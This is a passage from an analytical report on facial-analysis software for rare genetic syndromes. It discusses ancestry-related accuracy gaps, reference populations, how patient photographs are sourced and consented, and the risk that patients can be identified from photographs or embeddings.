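Developers can also add patients to GestaltMatcher's gallery without retraining the networks. Lesmann and colleagues started with a gallery of 4,911 photographs of Europeans and added the other 3,883 photographs in steps of 10%, repeating the process with ten random draws. Top-1 accuracy clearly rose for the non-European groups and stayed the same for Europeans, even when the gallery held all the photographs.

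A likely explanation is that the distance between two embeddings reflects every difference between the faces, including differences related to ancestry. If all the patients with Kabuki syndrome in the gallery are European, the embedding of a Rwandan girl with the syndrome may be fairly far from all of theirs. Adding one African patient with the syndrome could provide a much closer match, even if the software has no information about anyone's ancestry.

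Part of the improvement may have come from adding missing disorders to the gallery. GestaltMatcher can't suggest a disorder that isn't in its gallery, and some disorders may have had few or no European patients. The networks had also trained on patients of many ancestries, so the experiment doesn't show that a better gallery can make up for training only on Europeans.

The ranking rule that Hustinx and colleagues introduced in August 2026 could weaken the effect because it relies mostly on a disorder's centroid. If a disorder has 40 European patients and two African ones, the centroid will be close to the average European patient. A close match with one of the African patients affects only a quarter of the score. The gallery experiment used the older rule, so testing this would require repeating the experiment with the new one.

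Adding patients from a population for only a few disorders could also cause errors. If the only Congolese patients in the gallery have Down syndrome, a Congolese child with another disorder may match them because of shared ancestry. A similar effect may explain the many false alarms after developers retrained Face2Gene on African patients.

### Differences between healthy faces

*FaceKit* provides direct evidence that healthy faces differ between populations. It compared healthy people from three ancestry groups, allowing for age, sex and head position. Ancestry accounted for about 3% of the remaining variation in a typical measurement, but 24% in the length of the eye opening and 22% in the distance between the pupils, both of which doctors use to recognise syndromes.

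The Singapore study, by Jamuar and colleagues, found a similarly uneven pattern. People of Chinese and European ancestry differed clearly in nose projection and in the distance between the inner corners of the eyes, but hardly at all in face height or mouth width. One participant's nose projection was 1.2 standard deviations below the Chinese average, well within the usual range, but more than two standard deviations below the European average, far enough that Cliniface might report it as unusual.

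FaceKit's standard reference pools people from all three ancestry groups. Its developers also tried a separate reference for each group, using 194 patients with recorded ancestry. For each of 74 HPO terms, they checked whether patients with that feature differed clearly from the reference in the expected direction. With the pooled reference, 29 terms met this test, compared with 34 with the matched references. Matching gained six terms and lost one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.125).

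The pattern of the changes is more convincing than the five extra terms. The patients' typical deviation in the expected direction grew by 0.12 standard deviations for the half of the terms whose measurements vary most with ancestry, but hardly changed for the other half, as expected if matching removes a real source of error. The developers found no such pattern when they matched the reference by age or image resolution.

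FaceKit's test covered features that the patients had, while the Singapore test covered people without a known syndrome, and fewer of their features were flagged under the Chinese ranges. Together, the results suggest that a matched reference can make real signs easier to see and reduce false signs. Both tests were small, and neither measured whether more patients received the right diagnosis.

### Whether a syndrome changes every face in the same way

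To find out whether a syndrome itself looks different across populations, researchers need patients and healthy people from each one. For 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, *FaceKit*'s developers compared photographs of 434 patients (352 European, 51 African and 31 Asian) with those of 358 controls from the same three groups.

They used an interaction test, which asks whether the difference between patients and controls is the same in every group. For two groups, the quantity of interest is

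interaction = (African patients − African controls) − (European patients − European controls)

where each term is the average of a measurement. If the syndrome changes the measurement by the same amount in both groups, the interaction is zero, even if healthy African and European faces differ.

This design also deals with a flaw in the data. The patients' pictures came from a clinic and the controls' from a public collection of everyday photographs, so simply comparing patients with controls would mix the effect of the syndrome with the effect of the photography. The effect of the photography cancels out in the interaction, provided it is the same for every ancestry group.

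Five of the 120 measurements showed a significant interaction after correction for the number of tests, and four of those five were of the lips. The developers then repeated the analysis on the logarithms of the measurements, because a syndrome might change a feature by a percentage rather than by a fixed amount.

Suppose the average lip height, in arbitrary units, is 10 in European controls and 15 in African controls, and the syndrome increases it by 10% in both groups. The patients' averages are then 11 and 16.5, so the syndrome adds 1 unit in the European group and 1.5 in the African group, and the interaction is 0.5. On a logarithmic scale, the syndrome adds log(1.1) in both groups, so the interaction is zero.

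None of the four lip differences remained significant on the logarithmic scale. FaceKit's developers therefore conclude that the syndrome changes the face by the same proportion in all three groups, and that ancestry affects the results because of the reference used, not because the disease differs. They recommend comparing ratios on a logarithmic scale and using an ancestry-matched reference when a patient's ancestry is recorded.

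The published numbers support only part of this conclusion. The lip measurements were 7 to 10% larger in patients than in controls in the European and Asian groups, and 24 to 28% larger in the African group. If the effect were proportional, these percentages would be similar. Taking logarithms made the difference between the groups smaller, but the effect in the African group was still at least twice that in the others. With only 51 African patients, the test could easily miss a real difference of that size, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that the effect is the same across groups.

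The fifth measurement, which compares the spacing of the eye corners with that of the pupils, remained significant on both scales. Patients had a higher ratio than controls in some groups and a lower one in others. The overall interaction effect was small, but it doesn't fit the claim that the syndrome has the same effect everywhere.

Photography might still explain the lip results. The software has to locate the edge of the lips, and where it places that edge may depend on how lighting affects the contrast between lips and skin. If clinical and everyday lighting affect darker skin differently, the effect won't cancel out. The developers acknowledge this problem, and note that their evidence concerns a single syndrome and that data from the smaller groups can't rule out clinically important differences.

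The facial features of 22q11.2 deletion syndrome appear largely similar in Mexican and European patients. *Ontogeny of the facial phenotypic variability in Mexican patients* compared Mexican patients with Mexican controls. The patients had longer faces, wider-set eyes and a shorter groove between nose and mouth, consistent with the usual description of European patients. The paper also cites a European study whose patients had downslanting eye openings, which differ from that description, so features can also vary within one ancestry group.

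Comparisons with local controls are more informative than many clinical reports about this syndrome. Doctors who report that a long face isn't typical of Japanese patients, for example, may be judging length by European standards. A patient's face could be long for a Japanese child and still look ordinary by those standards. Readers can't tell from such reports whether the syndrome affects Japanese patients' faces differently or whether healthy Japanese and European faces differ.

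There is good evidence that healthy faces differ in ways that affect the software. There is too little evidence to tell whether syndromes also look different, and the answer may vary by syndrome.

### Recruiting patients and training separate programs

Unlike the other remedies, recruiting patients from underrepresented populations can help whichever kind of difference causes the accuracy gap. It may not take many patients. Top-1 accuracy for sub-Saharan Africans rose by 25 percentage points when GestaltMatcher's mixed training set included 119 photographs from that group, although this is a difference of only four or five of the roughly 18 test photographs.

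By April 2024, 138 clinicians at 106 institutions had contributed 2,312 previously unpublished photographs to GMDB. Lesmann and colleagues encourage contributions by letting doctors publish a case as a short report that other researchers can cite. This gives doctors in countries with few research grants a reason to take part, but GMDB's records include a diagnosis confirmed by a genetic test, and a citation doesn't pay for the test.

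*Consequences of 22q11.2 Microdeletion on the Genome, Individual and Population Levels* mentions a proposal to use facial software as an alternative to molecular testing in mixed populations. Countries where genetic testing is hard to obtain would depend on such software the most, but they have the fewest confirmed cases for training and checking it. Funding genetic tests for patients there would probably improve the software more than asking local doctors to upload photographs.

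Some hospitals may be unwilling or unable to send photographs abroad. *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (2025) applies federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of the network on its own patients' photographs and sends only the changes to the network to a central server, which combines them. This could bring in patients who would otherwise be missing from a central database, but it doesn't help a population whose patients have no diagnosis.

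Another option is to train a separate model for each population. In *Objective differential diagnosis of Noonan and Williams–Beuren syndromes in diverse populations*, this worked better than a single model for telling the two syndromes apart. Each separate model could adapt both to the healthy faces in its population and to how the syndromes appeared there, and the paper doesn't show which of these helped.

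Separate programs for each population are realistic for two fairly common syndromes but not for hundreds of rare ones, because some populations have too few patients. A single program can learn a disorder from patients of every population and still benefit from a few local examples.

### Synthetic faces and three-dimensional photographs

If patients are hard to find, developers can generate synthetic faces. *FaceKit* includes a generator trained on 4,559 photographs of people with 50 disorders. A user chooses a disorder, and the generator produces new faces that resemble those of patients with it. FaceKit's developers compared real and synthetic faces to see how well the generator reproduced the features that distinguish each disorder from the others.

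The synthetic faces reproduced the patterns in real faces well for many disorders, but less well for those with few patients. The typical correlation between real and synthetic patterns was 0.945 for disorders with 60 to 99 training patients. It was 0.604 for the four disorders with 13 to 19 patients, though the small numbers of images may explain part of the drop. The synthetic faces also varied slightly less than the real ones, especially around the eyes, nose and mouth. The developers did not test whether training on synthetic faces makes diagnosis more accurate.

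The generator is also a poor tool for closing an ancestry gap. Users can choose the disorder but not the ancestry, so the synthetic patients will probably be mostly European, like the real patients in GMDB. A developer could build a generator that lets users choose both, but it would still have to extrapolate how a disorder looks in any population with no patients in its training data.

Developers could guess how a syndrome looks in African patients by applying the changes seen in European patients to healthy African faces. This would work if the syndrome changed every face by the same proportion. If it didn't, the network would learn the wrong pattern from these synthetic patients, and testing it on more of them wouldn't reveal the mistake. Developers would also have to check that the generator doesn't reveal the identities of real patients.

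Three-dimensional photographs measure the face more directly, but they still need a suitable reference. Cliniface, which used them, flagged too many features in people of Chinese ancestry until it had reference ranges from Chinese faces.

Jamuar and colleagues needed almost three years to photograph 1,218 people with a special camera system. They estimated that detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take at least 30 people of each sex in each age band. With one-year bands from birth to 18, that means 1,080 children per population. They reduced the number needed by fitting growth curves across all ages, but still considered the 179 Malay and 96 Indian participants too few for separate references.

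The project did find a practical way to share data across borders. The photographs stayed in Singapore, and only the measurements, with each person's age and sex, went to the team in Australia that calculated the new ranges. Other countries could build references in the same way. But measurements of healthy people cannot replace the patient photographs that GestaltMatcher needs.

### Adding a few local cases

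Training on a small number of extra photographs can greatly improve accuracy for a syndrome if the software's training data included few patients with it. Hadj Sadok, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *DDX3X Syndrome*, studied eight girls and one boy at a hospital in Barcelona. DDX3X syndrome, which mostly affects girls, causes intellectual disability and delayed speech. After the researchers trained Face2Gene's research version on 21 more photographs from families in a Spanish patient association, it listed the syndrome among its first five suggestions in 92% of cases, an increase of 30 percentage points.

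It isn't clear what the 92% refers to. It may be a share of the photographs, since it can't be a share of the nine patients (eight out of nine would be 89%). The researchers also didn't report how often the retrained program suggested DDX3X syndrome for children with other conditions. As with the Congolese children, the program could recognise more patients just by suggesting the syndrome more often.

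The study didn't compare ancestry groups, so it is only indirect evidence that adding local cases can reduce an ancestry gap. It does suggest that patient associations can supply useful photographs quickly.

The program failed to recognise the boy before and after the additional training. Hadj Sadok and colleagues suggest that software trained mostly on girls may not work for boys. But the boy was also only mildly affected and had inherited the variant from a mother without symptoms, so his face may show few or no signs of the syndrome. More photographs of boys would help only with the first problem. When software misses a patient from an underrepresented population, it is likewise uncertain whether the training data or a mild presentation is the cause.

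### Whether to record ancestry

Developers need ancestry records to tell whether their software works equally well for different groups and to choose a reference matched for ancestry. These are strong reasons to collect ancestry data for research.

Developers can record the ancestry of people in their test set to compare accuracy between groups, and still leave ancestry out of the clinical tool. GestaltMatcher works without this information, and a more varied gallery can automatically improve its results for non-European patients. There is more reason to ask for a patient's ancestry with a tool like FaceKit, because it compares each measurement with a reference population.

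Asking for ancestry can cause errors if the label is wrong or too broad. Jamuar and colleagues cite research that found regional differences in facial shape even among Han Chinese people, so "Chinese" is a broad category. A narrower label will often fit a patient better but leaves fewer healthy people to build a reference from. How finely developers should divide the population may depend on the measurement. For example, people of Chinese and European ancestry could probably share a reference for mouth width.

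Children of mixed ancestry are a harder case. Averaging the references for the parents' two groups might not help, because children don't inherit exactly half of each facial difference from each parent.

The wrong reference can hide a real sign or make a healthy face look abnormal. Children with fetal alcohol syndrome tend to have short eye openings, but healthy people of Chinese ancestry also tend to have shorter eye openings than Europeans. If a child with one Chinese and one Swedish parent has the syndrome, a Chinese reference might make the child's eye openings look normal. A European reference might make a healthy sibling's eye openings look abnormal.

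An adjustment that makes a test more accurate for a group on average can still harm people in that group whom it fits badly. For years, for example, laboratories in the United States used formulas that gave higher estimates of kidney function for patients recorded as Black, which could delay a referral for specialist care or a transplant. In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a formula without race.

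Ancestry data can expose patients to other risks. Anyone with the link to a GMDB case can see the patient's sex, ancestry and disease gene without logging in. In a small community, these details might narrow down who the patient is. If software estimated ancestry from the face, doctors would not have to ask about it, but others could use the same function for ethnic profiling.

For measurement tools, a sensible compromise is to show the doctor more than one reference. Cliniface can already display a patient's measurement against both Chinese and European growth curves. A measurement that is unusual on both gives the doctor a stronger reason to investigate. If it is unusual on only one, the doctor can look at the child's parents and siblings before treating the feature as a sign of disease.

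## Where the photographs come from and what patients agreed to

Programs such as GestaltMatcher need photographs of people with a diagnosis, most of whom are children. Some photographs come from medical journals, clinics and patient groups. Companies also collect them from doctors and parents, and some researchers have gathered them from the web. What a family agreed to depends on how the photograph was collected, and some families may not know that their child's photograph was used to train software.

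### Photographs from medical journals

Doctors who describe a rare syndrome in a journal often print a photograph of the patient's face. To build GMDB, Lesmann and colleagues had final-year medical students search for such articles and enter the photographs and clinical details. By April 2024 the collection drew on 2,224 publications. Journals were its main source, and only about 21% of its facial photographs were previously unpublished.

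For each article, the team recorded the corresponding author's contact details to check whether reusing the material would infringe intellectual property rights. This check covers copyright, which often belongs to a publisher, but not the patient's wishes. Lesmann and colleagues also write that all patients gave informed written consent to participate. They probably mean the patients recruited by clinicians, because a child in a 1998 case report could not have signed a consent form for a database that didn't exist yet.

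Consent to publication is arguably enough. The parents let a journal show their child's face to strangers so that doctors could learn to recognise the syndrome, and GestaltMatcher has much the same purpose. GMDB also exposes the photograph less than a journal does, since users have to register. Lesmann and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which parents were more willing to have their child's picture in a controlled-access database than in an open-access journal. On that evidence, many parents who accepted the journal would have accepted the database too.

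A parent who agreed to a child's photograph appearing in a journal didn't agree to let software compare the face with thousands of others, or to let research groups elsewhere download it. On GMDB's current consent form, publication and AI training are separate decisions. If new patients decide on each separately, it is hard to see why earlier patients' consent to publication should count as consent to AI training.

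The GestaltMatcher Database (GMDB) lets a clinician who adds a case rely on an existing consent form if it permits publication or medical data sharing, according to its help page *What does “consent obtained” mean?*. Such a form seems adequate for showing the photograph to other doctors, but a weaker basis for training software or giving copies to outside developers. The GMDB team already collects authors' contact details, so it could also ask authors whether they can still reach the family.

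### GMDB's consent form

Patients who join GMDB through a clinic or a patient group give consent on paper or online. The team developed the online version with patient organisations, including Sirius, a German group for families affected by Smith-Magenis syndrome.

In an earlier form, which the GestaltMatcher Database has archived, a single consent covered storing the photographs, publishing them in journals and textbooks, and using them to teach students and train software. The form also stated that taking part was unlikely to benefit the patient directly.

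The current consent form for the GestaltMatcher Database separates most of these decisions. The basic consent covers both storage and AI training with a single box, so families can't agree to storage but refuse training. They can then choose separately whether to allow access by other institutions, use in teaching, publication in a journal, and contact about later studies.

The box for outside access may give parents the wrong idea of who will see the photographs. It refers to "medical professionals from other institutions", but GMDB also offers the photographs to computer scientists. The explanation next to the box mentions that other institutions may train algorithms and warns that someone may recognise the patient, but a parent is still likely to imagine a doctor in another hospital rather than a computer scientist.

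GMDB keeps the photographs of patients who refuse outside access in a private set. The others go into the FAIR set, which takes its name from a standard for research data that are findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Despite the name, the FAIR set is not open to everyone. Lesmann and colleagues describe four levels of access:

| Level | What it contains | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
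| Public | Statistics about the database and summary pages for citable case reports, without photographs | Anyone |
| FAIR | Photographs and clinical data that patients agreed to share | Registered users can view them, and approved researchers can download them |
| Restricted | Photographs and data in the private set | The Bonn group, for training GestaltMatcher |
| Patient-shared | A patient's own case | The patient, if the clinician sends an invitation |

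So "private" means that other users can't see the photograph, but the network still learns from it.

GMDB makes clinicians responsible for ensuring that patients have consented. They tick a box to confirm consent, keep the signed form and have to produce it only on request. The case appears on the website as soon as they submit it. Patients with online access can later add photographs, delete them or withdraw their consent without going through the clinic.

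In 2024 the online form was available only in German and English, although clinicians on several continents were contributing patients. Hallowell and colleagues point out that some communities regard genetic disorders as shameful and that some cultures are sensitive about photographs. Families there would need a careful explanation in their own language, and many of those places are where GMDB most needs more patients.

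### Outside researchers and the meaning of "public"

In 2024, according to Lesmann and colleagues, outside developers who wanted to download the FAIR set needed ethics committee approval for their study, and had to submit a proposal and agree to follow European data protection rules. An advisory board then decided by majority vote, usually within two to three weeks. All twelve board members co-wrote the paper on the database, and three of them are also listed as scientific advisers on FDNA's website. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but they mean the people who control access aren't independent of those who want the data used.

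The GestaltMatcher Database (GMDB) no longer lists a separate ethics approval among its requirements for requesting data. Instead, its board considers whether the project falls under the approval that the University of Bonn's ethics committee gave to GMDB itself. *How can I request the data included in GMDB?* lists the current requirements as an account, a research proposal and the board's approval. The person who submits the proposal must hold a permanent position equivalent to a full professorship.

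Song and colleagues' test of general-purpose language models shows how these rules can go wrong. The researchers used 4,746 photographs from GMDB without submitting their study to an ethics committee. They described GMDB as a legally obtained, publicly available dataset and cited a Chinese regulation that may exempt research on such data from review.

GMDB's photographs aren't public in the ordinary sense. Song and colleagues may well have followed GMDB's procedure, and the board may have decided that the Bonn approval covered their project. If so, the reason for not seeking another review would be that a committee had already approved this kind of research, not that anyone could obtain the photographs. The difference matters to families who agreed to controlled access, because a researcher who believes the photographs are public has little reason to ask before passing them on.

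Nothing suggests that this study harmed anyone, and because the models ran locally, no photographs had to be sent to an AI company. The problem is the label "publicly available", which other researchers could copy along with the method.

Song and colleagues probably worked in 2026 with a version of the database from April 2024, because one of their two test sets contained 882 photographs of 275 diseases, exactly the numbers in the test set that Lesmann and colleagues used. If a family had withdrawn consent between those dates, deleting the photograph in Bonn would not have removed it from copies elsewhere. GMDB would have to tell every approved researcher to delete it too, and trust them to do so.

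### What happens to a photograph in Face2Gene

Doctors usually upload a photograph to Face2Gene to get suggestions for one patient, but the upload can also help FDNA improve its product. FDNA's *HIPAA Compliance Declaration*, last updated in January 2023, explains how the company complies with the main US health privacy law. The stored information may include the photograph, the name of the case, the date of birth and the doctor's notes. FDNA encrypts this information, and other users can't see it unless the doctor chooses to share it. A learning algorithm runs on the stored data "anonymously" to improve the company's technology.

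Under the same declaration, doctors, as the users, are responsible for obtaining appropriate consent from patients. How much a family knows about training therefore depends on the doctor or the hospital's form. A form that mentions only "computer analysis of your child's photograph" would leave most parents unaware that the company also uses the photograph to train its software.

For *Computer-aided facial analysis as a tool to identify patients with Silver–Russell syndrome*, Ciancia, Goedegebuure and colleagues (2023) photographed 52 children in Rotterdam with the Face2Gene app. They first obtained written consent from parents or guardians and from children aged 12 or older, and families gave separate permission for the use of photographs as examples. A busy clinic might take less care. The researchers describe the original photographs as encrypted and available only to the person who submitted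 the case. That is consistent with FDNA's declaration, but the photographs may still be used for training even if no other doctor can open them.

Ciancia and colleagues explain that Face2Gene also shows doctors a composite face for each syndrome it suggests, made from photographs of affected people in its database. A composite of many patients probably reveals little about any one of them, but few parents would expect a photograph taken at a diagnostic appointment to be used this way.

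On its website, FDNA promises to use data only as families and clinicians have consented. It also works with pharmaceutical companies, contract research organisations and universities, and says this research is based on consent and on "de-identified, aggregate data". Families might welcome some of this work, since a company developing a drug for a rare syndrome may need to know how the syndrome usually develops. But FDNA's promise protects patients only as far as the original consent was specific. If a doctor's form mentioned research only in general terms, the family may not have realised that this could include research with drug companies.

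### Photographs from parents

On an undated page for a training project, FDNA also asks people directly to upload photographs of patients with a confirmed diagnosis, preferably several taken at different ages, and to give the patient's gender and ethnicity. Only FDNA's development team and selected medical researchers may see the photographs during the project. Afterwards FDNA converts them into "de-identified mathematical information", which it promises not to sell or share for commercial purposes. It is unclear from the wording whether FDNA then deletes the originals. The project wasn't available to people in the European Union, which FDNA attributes to recent updates to EU policies.

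Parents who upload a photograph to the Family Health Checker, FDNA's free app, do so for a different reason, which is to learn something about their own child. FDNA offers the app only in the United States. It combines facial analysis with information about the child's behaviour and symptoms, and FDNA uses the results to help parents find a specialist. The resulting record contains more than a photograph, and parents create it without a doctor or research nurse to explain what will happen to it.

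FDNA also presents the service as useful to school nurses. Parents should decide whether to send their child's photograph and behavioural history to a company, even if a nurse who notices an unusual face means well by checking it.

FDNA's *Terms Of Use* say that Face2Gene and the Family Health Checker have their own terms, which users must accept before they start. Parents who look for these rules on FDNA's website could easily read the company's *Privacy Policy* instead. That policy, dated July 2024, covers FDNA's websites. It says that the services are not for people under 18 and that FDNA doesn't want information about them, which would make no sense for an app that examines children's faces.

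Under FDNA's website policy, withdrawing consent has no retroactive effect, and the company may keep some data for purposes such as aggregate analysis. If FDNA sells its assets, the buyer may receive personal data and continue to use them under the same policy. A sale is plausible for a technology company, and Facebook bought the previous company of two of FDNA's founders. Before uploading a photograph, a parent would want to know whether the app's terms contain similar clauses and whether the photograph will be used to train the software.

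### Photographs from the web

Researchers can also collect photographs without contacting anyone. In 2014, the Oxford-led team that developed the Clinical Face Phenotype Space used public pictures from the internet. This let them quickly show that their method worked at a time when nobody offered outsiders a large collection of patients' faces.

People who put photographs on the web may not have meant them for researchers. A mother who posts a picture on a support group's page wants other families to see her daughter, and may never have considered that software could analyze it. Some pictures are also online although the family never chose to post them. Katsanis, Claes and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of U.S. public perspectives on facial recognition technology*, mention earlier research that found patients' medical photographs among Google's image results.

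Web collections give families the least control. A mother who doesn't know that her daughter's photograph is in a dataset can't ask for its removal, and deleting it from the original page doesn't delete the researchers' copy. The diagnosis is also less certain. A clinician can check the labels, as in the 2014 project, but can't confirm the result of a genetic test from a picture and a caption. GMDB avoids that problem by requiring a molecularly confirmed diagnosis, and families in contact with the clinic can ask it about the photograph.

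### Why consent is difficult

A large share of the patients in GMDB are children under ten. A parent consents for a three-year-old, who may feel differently at eighteen about having a photograph and a diagnosis in a database. The Rotterdam researchers also asked older children, which helps those who can follow the explanation. GMDB also provides separate information sheets for children. A fair system would contact patients again when they come of age, but clinics lose touch with many families long before then.

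Many of the syndromes cause intellectual disability, so some patients will never be able to weigh the risks. A legal representative can sign GMDB's form for them, but the patient's own view still matters. A young man with Down syndrome may have a clear opinion about strangers looking at his picture even if he doesn't understand what a neural network is.

Medical researchers normally protect patients' privacy by removing identifying details. In a photograph of a face, this would also remove the features the software analyses. A black bar across the eyes hides their spacing, and blurring the whole picture hides the mouth and nose too. GMDB replaces names with codes, but its consent forms state that someone may still recognise the patient.

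Relatives also have an interest in the photograph. Suppose one adult identical twin agrees to take part and the other refuses. The database then holds a face that could pass for the refusing twin's, along with a genetic diagnosis that almost certainly applies to both. Parents and siblings face a weaker version of this problem because they share some of the patient's features and may carry the same variant.

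Nobody can list in advance everything a later analysis might find. Hallowell and colleagues warn that combining photographs with genetic and clinical data could reveal false paternity, drug use or an unrelated disease. Cushing's disease, hepatitis and alcohol abuse can change a person's appearance. A family that agreed to a search for a rare syndrome may not want to learn about a parent's drinking. Hallowell and colleagues expect the duty to disclose such findings to differ between research and clinical care. A consent form could at least state whether researchers will look for these findings and whether they will report them to anyone.

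Withdrawing a photograph also takes more than deleting the file. In GestaltMatcher, the gallery can hold embeddings made from the photograph, and training on it can slightly change the network's settings. The Bonn group can delete the picture and its embeddings so that the patient no longer appears as a match, but removing the photograph's influence on the network would require retraining without it. GMDB's form promises the deletion of "all attributable data", which probably doesn't include the network's settings, because nobody can tell which part of them came from which patient.

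GestaltMatcher's design makes withdrawal easier for patients with the rarest disorders, because they appear only in the gallery. Deleting a patient's picture and its embeddings removes that patient completely from the current system. DeepGestalt has no gallery and keeps what it learned from a photograph only in its networks, so removing a patient's influence would require retraining.

### The case for sharing widely

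If a patient who withdraws was the only one in the gallery with a particular disorder, GestaltMatcher can no longer suggest that disorder. The next child who has it may wait years longer for a diagnosis, and that child's parents have no say in the decision to withdraw. This risk to later patients is the strongest reason to share photographs widely, and it applies to rare diseases more than to almost any other field of medicine.

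A syndrome that affects one in a million births would appear about seven times in ten years in a country with 700,000 births a year. Those seven children would probably attend different hospitals. Each hospital would have too few patients to learn the syndrome's typical facial features, but a database that collects cases from many countries can provide enough.

A low consent rate is especially damaging for disorders with few known patients, because it can leave them out of the gallery entirely. Suppose each family has a 40% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. For a disorder with two known patients, the chance that neither family agrees is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. With five patients, it is still about 8%. Families affected by a rare disease may be much more willing to agree, but even then some disorders would be missing by chance. Case reports help to fill these gaps, and requiring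 newly signed consent for every old photograph would exclude many patients whom nobody can trace.

Sharing photographs also lets other people check and improve the software. Lesmann and colleagues report that several outside groups used the FAIR set to develop more accurate methods, and that researchers had used it to compare patients' faces in 15 publications. Doctors in countries without their own research programmes benefit too. When a company keeps its photographs private, outsiders can test the finished product but can't find out which patients are missing from the training data.

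Hallowell and colleagues go further and argue that society should treat such health data as public goods instead of private resources. They worry that companies, universities and governments have a reason to restrict access to large collections because they see future value in them. Separate, closed collections would be less varied, so the software would be more biased. They call for new regulation to make sure that whoever controls the data acts in the public interest, but they don't conclude that anyone should be able to download the photographs.

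These arguments justify a large, shared collection with controlled access, and they give researchers a good reason to keep using old case reports. They don't justify vague consent forms, because a family can agree to wide sharing only if someone has told it who the users are. Writing a clear form is a small burden compared with the loss of a patient from the collection.

### What the public, clinicians and patients think

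Katsanis and colleagues surveyed 4,048 American adults in late 2020, and 2,010 of them answered detailed questions about faces in health research. The researchers described a study that would use participants' medical records, DNA and facial images, without sharing anything that would easily identify them. About 40% were willing to take part, 30% were unwilling and 30% weren't sure.

When people could leave out parts of the study, 41.7% would still have taken part fully. Another 24.8% would have withheld only their DNA, 22.0% both their DNA and facial images, and 11.5% only the images. So about a third would have withheld their facial images, even though they were told in the question that opting out could reduce the value of the research.

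On who should have access, 43.3% preferred a middle option that let qualified researchers use the data for health-related questions. Only 19.9% chose the most open option. GMDB's rules for the FAIR set are close to the middle option, which is a point in their favour, although no option had a majority.

About 47% of people were very or somewhat concerned about their privacy if researchers shared data that software derives from a face, compared with about 70% if they shared video. An embedding is this kind of derived data, so a company that promises to keep only "mathematical information" may sound safer to the public than it is.

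The companion article *U.S. Adult Perspectives on Facial Images, DNA, and Other Biometrics* (Katsanis, Claes and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 68% of people trusted healthcare providers to use facial images responsibly and 66% trusted health researchers, while most distrusted technology companies. Face2Gene involves both a doctor and a company. A mother who lets her doctor take the photograph may do so because she trusts the doctor, so she needs to know that a company will store the picture and learn from it.

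These surveys measured the general public's views on hypothetical studies. Parents whose child has gone five years without a diagnosis might accept far more risk, or they might be more protective because they know how strangers react to their child's face.

Clinicians, including those in the 2021 survey on Face2Gene, have also raised concerns about consent. The training data also matter to people's trust in the results. One participant in a 2023 study led by Nina Hallowell considered validated training data even more important than having the best technology (quoted in Machado, Silva and colleagues, 2026, *Social and ethical implications of AI-based facial technologies in medicine and healthcare*).

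Machado and colleagues reviewed 43 articles on the ethics of facial AI in medicine, published between 2016 and 2025. Privacy came up in 41 of them, consent in 39, stigma and labelling in 25, and the effect on relationships between patients and those who care for them in 22. The reviewers conclude that researchers have neglected stigma and the views of patients and the public.

The topic appears in 25 of the review's 43 articles, but the counts include passing mentions. All eight philosophical articles examined ethical questions in depth, compared with 10 of the 25 empirical ones. The review's figures are only a rough guide to the debate about syndromes, because it covers much more than genetic diagnosis, including patient monitoring and cosmetic surgery, and doesn't include the 2018 commentary by Hallowell and colleagues on rare diseases.

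Researchers in this field have neglected stigma, and this is a serious gap. A consent form can explain where a photograph will be stored, but some patients may object for other reasons, such as not wanting their face displayed as the typical example of a disorder. Researchers could show adults with these syndromes, including those with intellectual disability, a gallery page or a composite face and ask whether they would want to be part of it.

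## Whether patients can be identified from the data

GMDB replaces patients' names with codes, but their faces remain visible, so anyone who matches a photograph to a named person also learns that person's diagnosis. Researchers can lower the risk by sharing embeddings, a trained network or synthetic faces instead of the photographs, though each of these still carries some information about the patients.

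### Photographs

A neighbour or teacher may recognise a child in a photograph without software. A stranger can use face recognition to identify the child if another picture of them is online with their name.

Face recognition software can usually tell apart patients with the same syndrome, even though they resemble one another. *FaceKit* tested this on pairs of GMDB photographs that showed the same patient less than six months apart. A standard face recognition network compared each photograph with its partner and with 30 photographs of other patients who had the same disorder. The partner was the closest match in 607 of 618 comparisons (98%).

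The developers also searched for repeated patients in RDFace, a collection of 456 children's portraits without patient identifiers. Among pairs of portraits showing the same condition, face recognition flagged 10.7% as likely to show the same child. Someone could use the same method to link a picture in a research collection with one on a family's web page.

Finding one match among 31 photographs is much easier than searching a whole population, because a larger gallery is more likely to contain a lookalike. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy fell by about the same amount with each doubling of the gallery, as it grew from 1,000 to 64,000 people. Aging also makes the search harder, since a photograph of a two-year-old is a poor guide to how that person looks at twenty.

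Head scans can also reveal who a patient is. In *Facial feature removal in magnetic resonance imaging scans of adults*, Russell, Rafii and colleagues (2026) cite reports that software matched photographs to MRI scans with up to 98% accuracy. They substituted an average face for the real ones in scans of 37 adults with Down syndrome, and the brain measurements hardly changed. This method works for research that needs only the brain, but not for diagnostic software that needs the face.

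### Embeddings

Someone with a photograph of a named person and access to the same network can compute the photograph's embedding and look for a close match among the stored embeddings, even though people can't interpret an embedding by reading it. GestaltMatcher's embeddings are well suited to this kind of matching because four of the twelve for each photograph come from its general face recognition network.

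Software can also turn an embedding back into a picture. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) did this for 1,000 celebrity portraits and checked whether four other recognition systems accepted the rebuilt faces as the same people. On average, the systems accepted 77% and 84% of the faces rebuilt from two ordinary networks' embeddings, and between 68% and 84% of those rebuilt from the embeddings of four networks designed to protect privacy.

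These tests used a threshold at which a system wrongly accepts about 1% of strangers as a match. A rebuilt face that passes shows that the embedding retains much of the information that identifies a person. But that face could also match about 10,000 other people in a database of a million, so passing alone doesn't identify one person.

Simple precautions may not remove the risk that patients can be identified. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) cites earlier work in which part of an embedding was enough to rebuild a face accurately. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) describes linking privacy-altered faces to real identities without rebuilding a picture.

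There is less evidence for patients. *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* describes a fairly simple network trained to rebuild GMDB patients' faces from embeddings. Some of the results resembled the originals, and even poor ones could show a patient's gender. The paper warns that a very unusual face might be recognisable from an imperfect reconstruction, which would put patients with the most distinctive syndromes at greatest risk. It judges the resemblance by eye and gives no success rate.

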